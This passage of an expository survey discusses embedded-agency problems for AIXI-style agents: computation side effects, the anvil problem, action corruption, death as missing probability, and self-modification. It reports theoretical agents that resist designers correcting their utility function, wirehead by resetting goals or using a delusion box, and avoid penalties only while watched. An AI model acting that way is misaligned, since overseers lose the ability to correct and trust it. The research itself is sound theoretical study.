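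$$\max_{a,\,c}\,u(a,c)=2\qquad\qquad\max_{a}\,u(a,\text{high})=1$$

In every round that AIXItl plays, $c$ is high, so AIXItl can learn that Omega always defects and that each action earns 1. These predictions will stay correct for as long as it plays. AIXItl is also right that the two actions are equally good. It never considers the alternative worth 2, because its calculation has no term for computing less. Improving its predictions cannot fix this, since they are already correct.

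AIXItl's limits cause a separate problem with prediction. Soares describes a predictor limited to worlds that take at most $t$ computing steps between turns. The predictor itself needs more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains and computes it must also need more than $t$. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. This does no harm in the HeatingUp game, because "Omega always defects" is a very short program that predicts every round.

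Giving AIXItl a thermometer wouldn't help either. It could learn that its own machine is always hot and, by watching other robots play, that cold machines earn 2. But it would still have no action that cools its own machine.

The outcome changes if some ordinary action affects the heat that Omega detects. Suppose one of Rob's commands switches on a fan that keeps the thermometer cool. AIXItl can learn to use the fan as it would learn any other new plan made from existing actions. It may then earn 3, because Omega no longer notices the calculation that makes exploiting possible. Off-channel influence therefore does not reduce the agent's reward if one of its actions can offset it.

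Another suggestion is for Rob to compute heavily in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that Omega can infer nothing from its temperature. That might work against an opponent that learns, but Omega follows a fixed rule and would defect every time.

### What an agent could have done

An obvious fix is to add the amount of computing to the things the agent chooses. This requires defining what a physical machine could have done, which is harder than writing down a set of symbols.

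Soares uses a one-player version of the game to show the difficulty. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This requires an enormous amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent overheats, so the reward is then 0 whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the reward is 1 for P and 10 for X.

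The standard measure of how well such agents perform cannot represent this game. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it as a general definition of machine intelligence. It adds up the rewards that an agent $A$ earns in computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$LH(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A)$$

Here $R_M(A)$ is the agent's total reward in environment $M$, and $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$. A program that looks up its actions in a table therefore gets the same score as one that spends hours calculating the same actions. But if both choose P in front of Soares's box, the first could earn 1 and the second 0.

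Soares notes that whether a clever agent could take all ten prizes without overheating depends on its particular hardware and surroundings. A more basic problem is that if the machine is deterministic, its program and inputs already determine how much it computes and what it outputs. It is then unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had done something else. This question does not arise for AIXI, because its environments are functions that accept any action as input.

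*Embedded Agency* shows how badly an embedded agent can go wrong with even a trivial choice. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will not take some action $A$. The probability of any result $B$, given that it takes $A$, is then undefined:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\,\&\,A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

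An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent could prove the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", it would take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the statement would be true if the agent could prove it, and the agent can prove this too.

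By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. So, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This agent's action set already included taking the $10. Adding "compute less" to an embedded agent's action set would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the agent also needs a sound way to evaluate options it will not take. More radical proposals do not treat the agent as separate from its environment, and the most extreme one treats it as bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

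### Rewiring the agent

Some critics of the Precommitment game blame the robot's wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs a component that turns output symbols into physical events. If this component can't carry out "move right", no program can get Rob into the right cell, however intelligent it is. On this view, the game exposes a poor connection between AIXItl and the robot and gives no grounds to doubt AIXItl's reasoning.

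Soares's claim concerns AIXItl's optimality. Hutter's theorem shows that AIXItl is superior to every program it could accept, but once AIXItl runs on a machine inside the world, a short program can beat it. AIXItl also can't correct a poor connection to the world, because it can act only through that connection.

Another reply changes the connection so that AIXItl writes whole programs. A small control program sends the state of Rob's computer to AIXItl as an observation, and AIXItl returns a new program as its action. The control program saves a backup of the current state in a spare register, then loads and runs the new program. The new program's last instruction restores the backup, and AIXItl then receives its next observation. AIXItl must write in a language in which every program eventually halts, and its programs have no access to the backup. These two restrictions stop it from destroying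 itself by accident.

This version can win the Precommitment game. AIXItl can now put the required code into the first eight registers, and over many rounds it can learn that doing so earns $100. It chooses the same way as before, but the engineer has replaced its alphabet of robot commands with an alphabet of programs. The reply therefore shows that a machine running AIXItl can rewrite its own code. It also supports the diagnosis that the earlier version lacked this option because its alphabet did not include it.

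The same design could help in the HeatingUp game. AIXItl does nothing while one of its programs is running. If it wrote a short program that cooperated for the next 100 rounds, the machine could cool down and earn 2 in most of them. The machine would still be hot in the rounds when AIXItl was choosing the program.

This AIXItl still has some effects that do not pass through its actions. It does not know that the robot it is programming also runs AIXItl, and it has no control over the backup. An Omega that required the spare register to be empty would defeat it. If AIXItl's programs handled the backup themselves, under strict checks, it could store the copy somewhere else.

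A cruder design leaves out the backup and connects AIXItl's output directly to its own program registers. The machine runs AIXItl on the first step, and on later steps it runs whatever AIXItl wrote. AIXI's formula contains a "max" for every future step, on the assumption that the same maximisation will choose all later actions, and AIXItl is built on the same assumption. A machine that can overwrite its own maximisation breaks this assumption, so Hutter's theorem no longer applies. The agent's predictions are also no longer guaranteed to improve with experience, since the new program may have no model of the environment.

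AIXItl would probably ruin itself early on because it starts without knowing what its registers do. Any agent that begins with so little knowledge faces the same danger. The short program that wins the game avoids this danger only because its author already knew the rules.

People also have little control over their own hardware. Suppose a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient can't set individual neurons, but can direct attention or think about something calming. The comparison makes AIXItl's failure seem less peculiar, though it doesn't restore the claim that AIXItl is optimal. Critics also object that such situations hardly ever arise in practice, which is surely right for a trade that depends on the contents of eight registers. By-products of computing are a more common concern, since attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how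 much time or power a chip uses.

The most basic objection is that AIXI has no source code, because no program computes it. Omega therefore has nothing to read, and the heat from running AIXI is undefined. The games test AIXItl instead, and other approximations of AIXI might do better. Theoretical repairs that keep unlimited computing don't address the heat. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses can include agents like itself, but they point out that it is still computationally unbounded. Its formula, like AIXI's, has no variable for the amount of computing.

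A bounded approximation could have an inner layer that decides which calculations an outer layer runs. "Stop calculating" would then be one of the agent's actions, and the results of its calculations would be among its percepts. Such an agent could learn to stay cool in the HeatingUp game if the inner layer itself needs little computation. It still couldn't choose how much heat the inner layer gives off, and a third layer to control that would also give off heat.

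## Can damage and upgrades to the agent be treated as facts about its environment?

A robot that runs AIXItl can break, and an engineer can fit it with a faster processor. AIXI's formula allows for neither, because it assumes that the same maximisation will choose every later action. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. AIXI's defenders answer that damage and upgrades only change the effects of the agent's actions, and that AIXI is very good at learning those effects.

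### The argument from the anvil

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops Yudkowsky's argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Suppose the agent knows everything about its robot, and its percepts include a scanner's report of the state of each transistor. It can then try to predict what the scanner will report after the anvil falls. But in every future it considers, it still chooses the best action based on accurate memories, because the formula allows nothing else.

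Bensinger says AIXI lacks an indexical hypothesis, which is a hypothesis about which thing in the world one is. AIXI can consider any computable account of the physical world, including one with a computer under an anvil, but it can't consider the hypothesis that it is that computer. If it saw an anvil crush an identical robot, it would learn what anvils do to such robots but conclude nothing about its own ability to choose. A person, by contrast, can watch a drug affect someone else and infer what the drug would do to their own mind or body.

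Xia suggests that the programmers could train the agent by reducing its reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to avoid what the programmers notice, and they may not notice an unfamiliar danger. The agent may also work out that the penalty depends on a person pressing a button, and explore the cliff edge when nobody is there. Some robots, such as one used for mountain rescue, also need to go near cliffs.

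Bensinger would rather change the hypotheses to make the agent learn how the world is linked to its experience. In AIXI this link is fixed, so the agent receives the percept 3 exactly when the environment's program outputs 3. Bensinger's hypotheses would each combine a physical world with a bridge hypothesis, which specifies the physical states that go with each of the agent's experiences. Simpler combinations would get more weight. An agent that had learned that its experiences depend on a certain processor could then work out from ordinary physics that crushing the processor would end them.

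The proposal is informal, and Bensinger admits that nobody has shown that such a prior would do better. One reader objected that AIXI can already learn such links, for example how a lens that turns the image upside down relates the world to its percepts, so it is unclear what a bridge hypothesis adds. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal approach to the same problem, which Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

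### Another computable environment

Three AIXI researchers commented on a draft of the dialogue, and Bensinger published their comments without names. One of them described an environment in which, after step 718, choosing one action has the effect of another. AIXI chooses to stretch out the left arm and sees the right arm move. This seems to be a change to the agent, but it is also just another computable environment. Let $s(a_{1:t})$ be the agent's action sequence with every "left" after step 718 replaced by "right". If $\nu$ is the environment without the fault, the environment with the fault is

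$$\nu'(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,s(a_{1:t}))$$

A program for $\nu'$ is a program for $\nu$ with a few extra lines, so the universal mixture contains $\nu'$ from the start, with a lower weight than $\nu$. The weight of $\nu'$ increases when the wrong arm moves at step 719.

The specialist applies the same reasoning to the sensors. If a fault changes the percepts in a computable way, the agent still faces a computable environment. If the change is incomputable, no computable agent could fully learn it either. The specialist grants that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubts that people can either. As for the anvil, any learner may do something fatal before learning that it is dangerous. A parent among Bensinger's readers made the same point about small children, who survive because adults watch them.

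In reply, Bensinger separates mistakes caused by too little data, which a child eventually outgrows, from mistakes caused by a bad prior. Bensinger also concedes that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually acquired one. The dispute is therefore about what AIXI can learn from experience.

### Chosen actions and executed actions

The specialist's reply works if the history records the action that AIXI chose. But if it records the action that the robot carried out, the history shows no sign of the fault. When AIXI chooses left and the fault turns this into right, the history contains "right", followed by a movement of the right arm.

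Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. Cole Wyeth disagreed, until they realised they had different ideas about what AIXI does after a history it would not have produced. The formula does not specify this, because a machine that always carries out AIXI's choices never produces such a history.

In the simplest extension, the agent takes the recorded actions as given, updates on the percepts, and picks the best next action. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The friend's odd button presses are not evidence about the rules of the game, and the new player expects full control from now on.

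The other extension ignores the recorded actions. It uses only the percepts, and recalculates what AIXI would have chosen at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The recalculated choices are

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

At each step $t$, the agent outputs $a^*_t$ regardless of what the robot did before. The extra work makes step $t$ take roughly $t$ times as long.

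Wyeth represents action corruption by a function $f$. If the agent chooses $a_i$, then $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$ is the probability that the robot carries out $a'_i$ instead. This probability may depend on the chosen action, on the actions that the robot carried out before, and on the percepts so far. Folding the corruption into the true environment $\mu$ gives a combined environment:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

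The formula sums over every sequence of actions the robot might have carried out, weighting each by its probability given the agent's choices. The resulting environment, like any other, depends only on those choices. If $f$ is computable and $\mu$ is in AIXI's mixture, then $\mu_f$ is too.

By Wyeth's theorem, every sequence of percepts has the same probability whether the recalculating agent acts in $\mu$ while $f$ corrupts its actions or ordinary AIXI acts in $\mu_f$ without corruption. Since rewards are part of the percepts, the expected reward is the same too.

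The proof is short. The recalculating agent's choices depend only on the percepts, so after given percepts it is certain to choose $a^*_i$ at each step. The probability that the robot carries out $a'_{1:t}$ and receives $e_{1:t}$ is therefore

$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a^*_i,e_{<i})$$

Adding this up over all possible $a'_{1:t}$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$, which is also the probability that AIXI receives these percepts in $\mu_f$.

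Wyeth concludes that the recalculating agent deals with computable corruption optimally. It does as well as AIXI does in any other environment from its mixture, but AIXI does not always do well in these environments. A dogmatic prior can stop the recalculating agent from ever finding out what a magnet does to its arm, just as it can stop AIXI from ever pressing a key.

### A magnet on a fuse

In the dialogue, Xia suggests teaching AIXI about its hardware by holding a magnet to one of its fuses. Suppose a robot can press a button, wait, or push a magnet away from its fuse. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1, and the other actions give 0. When the magnet is on the fuse, the robot's attempts to press the button fail 30% of the time, and it waits instead. The expected reward for choosing to press is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

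The agent presses the button 50 times without the magnet and receives a reward each time. It then chooses to press 100 times with the magnet in place, and 70 of the presses work. The two extensions of AIXI learn different things from these steps.

| | What it takes its 100 actions with the magnet to be | Expected reward per press, magnet on | Expected reward per press, magnet off |
|---|---|---|---|
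| Accepts the recorded actions | 70 presses and 30 waits | 1 | 1 |
| Recalculates its choices | 100 presses | 0.7 | 1 |

In the recorded actions, every press brings a reward of 1. The agent that accepts them expects its next press to work, so it sees no reason to move the magnet. The recalculating agent knows that it would have pressed every time, and that 30 presses brought no reward. The failures began with the magnet, and the agent can rule out a button that always fails 30% of the time, because such a button would have less than a one in fifty million chance of working 50 times in a row.

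Pushing the magnet away takes one step, which earns nothing. With $N$ steps left, the recalculating agent compares $N-1$ with $0.7N$, and moves the magnet if at least four steps remain. With 100 steps left, it expects 99 points if it moves the magnet and 70 if it doesn't. If a visitor later offers it 5 points to leave the magnet on the fuse for another 100 steps, it compares 75 with 100 and refuses. The other agent expects 105, accepts, and gets about 75.

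An anvil can be treated as a stronger version of the magnet. Before giving the agent strong arms, engineers could let it experience many small, reversible faults. From these it could learn the physical laws by which interference with a certain machine changes what the robot does. It could then infer from the same laws that crushing the machine would make every later action fail, so it would expect a reward of 0 at each step and leave the anvil alone. This last step is an informal argument, which assumes that the machine approximates AIXI very well and that the agent generalises from weak interference to complete destruction.

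An agent that understands the robot's physics, including that the processor moves the arm, need not conclude that its own choices do nothing. AIXI's hypotheses receive those choices as inputs, so they don't have to compute them, and the choices predict the arm's movements perfectly except when something interferes. Predicting the arm from physics would require working out the processor's whole calculation. The simpler explanation is therefore that the agent's choices move the arm except when something interferes, which is all the agent needs to know to avoid the anvil.

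A reader of Bensinger's dialogue imagined a similar discovery. AIXI notices a large computer whose outputs always match its own, changes the computer slightly, and finds that its actions now have different effects. Bensinger answered that AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and would be less careful with it than with itself. But the computer is AIXI's only means of affecting its rewards, so AIXI has a strong reason to look after it even if it doesn't think of the computer as itself.

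### Death as missing probability

A crushed robot receives no percepts at all, which is different from receiving rewards of 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) represents this with the existing mathematics, although the dialogue treats it as something AIXI cannot represent.

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death. After history $h$ and action $a$, it is

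$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If a press leads the agent to observe a coin with probability 0.6 and no coin with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that no percept arrives. In that case the agent never acts again, because its policy can't determine the next action without another percept.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent like AIXI values this outcome exactly as it values a state with a reward of 0 forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death, so an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death as long as some other action has a positive value. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse this. The robot with the magnet on its fuse earns 0.7 per step. If its owner subtracts 1 from every reward, the robot earns −0.3 per step while death is still worth 0, so it would now prefer the anvil.

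AIXI also can't observe its own death, which distorts what it learns about fatal risks. Suppose it gives equal weight to two otherwise identical environments, one safe and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it survives 50 steps, the dangerous environment's weight has fallen to about 0.5%, since $0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$. Martin and colleagues show that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual course of action tends to zero, whatever the real risk is. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps. AIXI therefore learns much more from reversible faults, such as a failed press, than from narrow escapes, because it can observe the fault.

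It is less clear that the missing probability tends to appear where the real dangers are, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it does. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They also offer an alternative interpretation of the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, in which case a cautious agent assumes the worst continuation.

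The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2, but each use of action 2 ends the percepts with probability 1/2, before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

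so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because this environment has no smaller reward. That adds another 2/3, and always choosing action 2 is now worth 4/3. If 0 is among the possible rewards and none is negative, the worst continuation pays nothing, and the two readings agree.

### Does simplicity count against death?

Even if AIXI can represent death, it might not expect an anvil to kill it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes a special "death" percept and rules out every hypothesis in which anything but more "death" follows it. Bensinger objects that this would rarely help, because AIXI favors shorter programs. Whatever the agent has seen so far, a program that predicts "death" next needs extra code for something that has never happened, so it is longer than one that continues the old pattern. Bensinger compares the agent to someone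 whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning, and who may expect another injury but not that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

Xia points out that a simple pattern sometimes predicts an ending. For example, after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good guess is 2 and then 0 forever. Bensinger answers that an agent's experience on its way to a cliff doesn't follow such a regular pattern.

Some readers argued that simplicity can favour the prediction of death once the agent knows some physics. One of them imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, the agent loses its percepts from that city and its ability to act there. The simplest rule is that this happens whenever a machine is destroyed. This rule predicts that the agent will see nothing and do nothing anywhere once all the machines are destroyed.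 A program that predicts survival after the loss of the last machine needs extra bits to encode an exception.

This is better evidence than the destruction of a twin, which doesn't change the agent's own percepts. It also answers Bensinger's objection for agents that have suffered partial damage, but an agent with no such experience may well expect its percepts to continue. It matters little whether the agent predicts an end to its percepts or a black screen with a reward of 0 forever, because the two have the same value by Martin and colleagues' theorem.

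### Upgrades that improve reasoning

A stronger arm or a sharper camera changes which percepts follow which actions, so AIXI can learn to seek one. AIXI can also represent being replaced by a better reasoner because, as one of Bensinger's readers noted, its mixture includes programs that ignore all of its outputs after a certain action and let another program control the robot. But AIXI will never expect the replacement to choose better from the same percepts, because its own policy already has the highest expected reward of any policy under its mixture, including the replacement's.

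This is correct for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. A real approximation could benefit from a faster processor, and it might discover this by recalculating its past choices. Suppose a slow processor makes a robot choose the wrong key in 20 out of 100 puzzles. After an upgrade, the robot recalculates its choices and finds that it would now choose differently in those 20 puzzles. The 20 old choices look like corrupted actions, and the corruption stopped on the day of the upgrade. The robot might conclude that more computing power makes its actions more reliable. Wyeth thinks that some approximations could learn this, but has not been able to prove it because their calculations may not stabilize.

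The robot gets this evidence only after the upgrade. Before then, it repeats its old mistakes when it recalculates on the slow processor, so it finds no corruption. Once it has the faster processor, its recalculations match its recent choices, including any that are still wrong, so it has to extrapolate from the first upgrade to want a second. Damage to the processor can mislead the robot in the opposite direction. A robot that has become worse at puzzles may recalculate its old, correct choices, get different answers, and treat the correct ones as corrupted.

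Making the agent part of its own hypotheses doesn't settle how it should value upgrades. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call it an open question how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement, since reflective AIXI, like AIXI, has unlimited computing power.

### Interference with memory and calculation

Wyeth's theorem assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly. Suppose the magnet also erases the record of every step on which a press failed. The robot recalculates its choices from the remaining record, finds that every recorded press gave a reward of 1, and concludes that the magnet is harmless. Bensinger points out in the dialogue that an agent can't learn from tampering that makes it forget the tampering. A paper log of the failures might not help, because AIXI's formula takes the stored percepts as certain and treats the log as one more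 object in the world.

The function $f$ also leaves out how the agent made its choice. If the fuse fails only when the processor is hot, the agent can't protect it by choosing to compute less, as in the HeatingUp game.

Interference can also depend on the agent's own computations. An engineer could connect the magnet to the register that holds the machine's estimate of the button's value, so that the magnet switches on when the estimate is high. AIXI's estimates are incomputable, so its mixture may contain no environment that matches this one exactly. A bounded agent's estimates are computable, but predicting them may take more computing than its hypotheses allow. The specialist is right that no computable agent can fully learn an incomputable fault, but a single wire could produce a computable fault that is still too hard for a real machine to predict.

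### The same two buttons

When AIXI learns about damage or an upgrade, it always learns a new consequence of an old symbol. Faulty arms, swapped wires, better cameras, and permanent loss of control can all be learned this way. An old symbol can even come to operate a device that the agent has never controlled. Suppose an engineer disconnects the agent's left button and attaches the wire to a middle button. When the agent chooses "left", the middle button goes down, and the agent learns what happens next. The formula for $\mu_f$ still applies, because the actions that the robot carries out can come from a larger set than the actions that the agent chooses.

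But the agent can no longer press the left button, even though it still chooses between two symbols. A third wire with its own symbol would have given it one more choice, but no corruption function defined on the old alphabet covers that symbol.

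## What changes when self-modification is added to the list of actions?

An engineer can let an agent choose its own modifications by including them in its action set before it starts. Each action then pairs an ordinary output with the program that will choose the next action. An agent with two buttons and three programs to choose from has six actions, such as "press left now, and run program 3 from the next step on".

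### An agent that picks its next program

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, split the agent into a program and an executor that runs it. The program is a piece of text, which the agent can replace. The executor is an imaginary device that finishes any calculation instantly, even an infinite one. At step $t$ it runs the current program $c_{t-1}$ on the history $h$ and obtains a pair:

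$$\langle a_t, c_t\rangle = E(c_{t-1},h)$$

The agent can choose any program below a fixed length, which Orseau and Ring expect to be tens of kilobytes. If a program never halts or gives an invalid output, the executor performs a default action and leaves the program unchanged.

AIXI's formula has to change too, because it assumes that the same maximisation will make every later choice. In the new formula, the value of a pair depends on what the chosen program $c$ would do next:

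$$v(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's prior, $o$ is the next observation, $u$ scores the history, and $w$ weights each score by how far in the future it comes. AIXI's formula would have a "max" over the next action where this one has $c(h')$, the pair that program $c$ would choose after the history $h'$. An AIXItl whose output overwrites its own program lacks this term, so it can't predict how rewriting itself will change its later choices.

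As long as the environment can't see the program, this agent gains nothing by changing it. It can simulate any program on the list and copy that program's outputs, so it never needs to install one.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring then let the environment read the program, so that the choice of program can affect what the agent observes. This would help in the Precommitment game, because the agent could now choose the code that Omega inspects.

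Self-modification also exposes the agent to an offer that Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist whom you trust completely proposes an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but as intelligent as a stone. For the agent, the operation means installing a program that always outputs action 0 and never changes itself. The table shows how agents with four different aims respond.

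| Agent | What raises its score | What the offer promises | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Rewards from the environment | The maximum reward at every step | Yes, if the offer is credible enough |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, preferably soon | The only way to reach the goal | Yes, for some goals |
| Predictive | Correct predictions of the next observation | Observations that are easy to predict | Unclear |
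| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Complex observations it could not get otherwise | Yes |

The reward-seeking agent has to consider that the scientist may be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the offer is genuine, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent would earn by refusing a genuine offer. Over $m$ steps, accepting is worth at least $pm$. Refusing is worth at most $(1-p)m + p\bar r m$, even if every other environment pays the full reward to an agent that refuses. The agent therefore accepts whenever

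$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent accepts if the offer is more than two-thirds likely to be genuine. With an average of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. It may accept at lower probabilities, because the bound uses a generous estimate of the value of refusing.

The goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents also accept the operation, by elimination. As their other attempts fail, they give less weight to environments in which they could succeed without it, until accepting looks best. The predictive agent's choice is harder to judge. It accepts if it already knows its environment. If it is still learning, it must understand the environment well before it can trust the offer, and by then it may predict well enough without the operation. Orseau and Ring also describe a survival agent, whose score depends only on preserving its original program. It always refuses,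 since accepting would by definition reduce its score.

Orseau and Ring present these arguments as informal. The arguments don't show that accepting is foolish, because if the offer is genuine, the simpleton collects more reward than its clever predecessor would have. The gambit also undermines a standard test of learning, which compares a learner with an agent that knows the environment and has the same history. If the learner becomes a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. The two then make identical choices forever, so the learner passes the test. Orseau and Ring looked for a better test but found none without problems.

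### Whose goals, and whose choices?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let the agent change its goals as well. They represent a goal by a utility function, a rule that scores each history between 0 and 1. For a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI, the score is simply the latest reward. An action takes one of two forms:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$$

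Each action now has two entries. One is the ordinary output $\check a_t$, and the other is the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. A new utility function changes behaviour too, because the later agent will choose whatever scores best under that function.

How the agent rates such an action depends on its value function. Everitt and colleagues compare three, all with the same basic form:

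$$Q(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

The expectation is over the next percept, $h'$ is the history including that percept, and $V^\pi(h')$ is the value of letting policy $\pi$ choose from then on. The value functions differ in which $u$ and $\pi$ they use. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but recognizes that the new policy will make the later choices.

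Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of two steps. The left button gives a coin half the time, and the right button never does. The agent's present utility function scores 1 for a coin and 0 for no coin, and future scores count in full. At the first step, while pressing left, the agent can also switch to a utility function that scores 1 whatever happens. After the switch it would have no reason to prefer either button, and we assume it would break the tie by pressing right.

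| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent scores both steps with the new function, so the coins no longer matter. The ignorant agent counts coins but wrongly expects to press left again at the second step. The realistic agent correctly predicts that it will lose half a coin on average by switching.

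Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each case. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that scores 1 is optimal, since no policy can have a higher value. In their example, a chess-playing agent that types its moves discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function by typing a command, and then it has no reason to play well.

An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, so it may ruin itself by accident. This result assumes that no policy on the list depends on past modifications. An agent is typically ignorant in this sense if its design treats it as separate from its world, as AIXI's formula does.

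A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that also choose optimally by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The proof is by contradiction. If a new policy would choose badly after some possible percept, the realistic value of switching to it would include the resulting loss of utility. Switching would then have a strictly lower value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent would not switch.

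Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) described an agent that does not modify itself, assuming that it would make such a change only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later dropped this assumption and showed that the agent is safe however it chooses between equally good actions. It can still make harmless changes, such as adopting a faster program that behaves the same way. But it would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function, and it might remove a rule that made it explore.

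The theorem is compatible with the Simpleton Gambit, even though Orseau and Ring's agents also judge the future realistically, because Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts do not depend on self-modifications. In the gambit they do, since the environment reads the agent's program and rewards the simpleton. A realistic agent might therefore damage itself if the environment rewarded the damage, even if it would never do so when its program had no effect on its percepts.

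### Learning the value of a listed option

In both models, the designers anticipated self-modification and included it in the action alphabet. The agent estimates the value of each change, but it does not discover that it can change itself. Everitt and colleagues even assume that the agent knows from the start which self-modification each action makes. They describe learning this from experience as an important next step.

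*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau's companion to their paper on the gambit, comes closer to modelling discovery. Part of each action is a program for a "delusion box", a device that can alter observations before they reach the agent, but the agent doesn't know this in advance. Once they learn about the box, the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and predictive agents use it to give themselves ideal observations. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use it constantly, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside the box. But the argument starts after the discovery, since Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. The agent also discovers a new effect of symbols it could already output, rather than a new symbol.

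The same is true of the chess player, which could type the fatal command from its first move. Everitt and colleagues also mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. Both use ordinary motor commands, so a physical agent may be able to modify itself without any additions to its alphabet. For such an agent, the pair notation separates a symbol's effect on the outside world from its effect on the agent. This lets the value function predict the agent's later choices correctly, which is an improvement on AIXI, but it gives the agent no new options.

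*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a working agent that edits its own neural network. The agent found that its replies ran past their limit far more often when they began by restating what "the user" wanted than when they began with the goal. It wrote many edits and kept one, a small change to a single layer that cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes) by about 8% per episode. A nightly run on 256 reserved tasks checked the agent's improvements, and once failed to confirm one that the agent had seen in its own smaller tests. The agent found a useful change that nobody had specified for it, but the researchers had set up the self-editing loop, and the edit changed how the agent uses its outputs without adding new ones.

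### What a list of all programs leaves out

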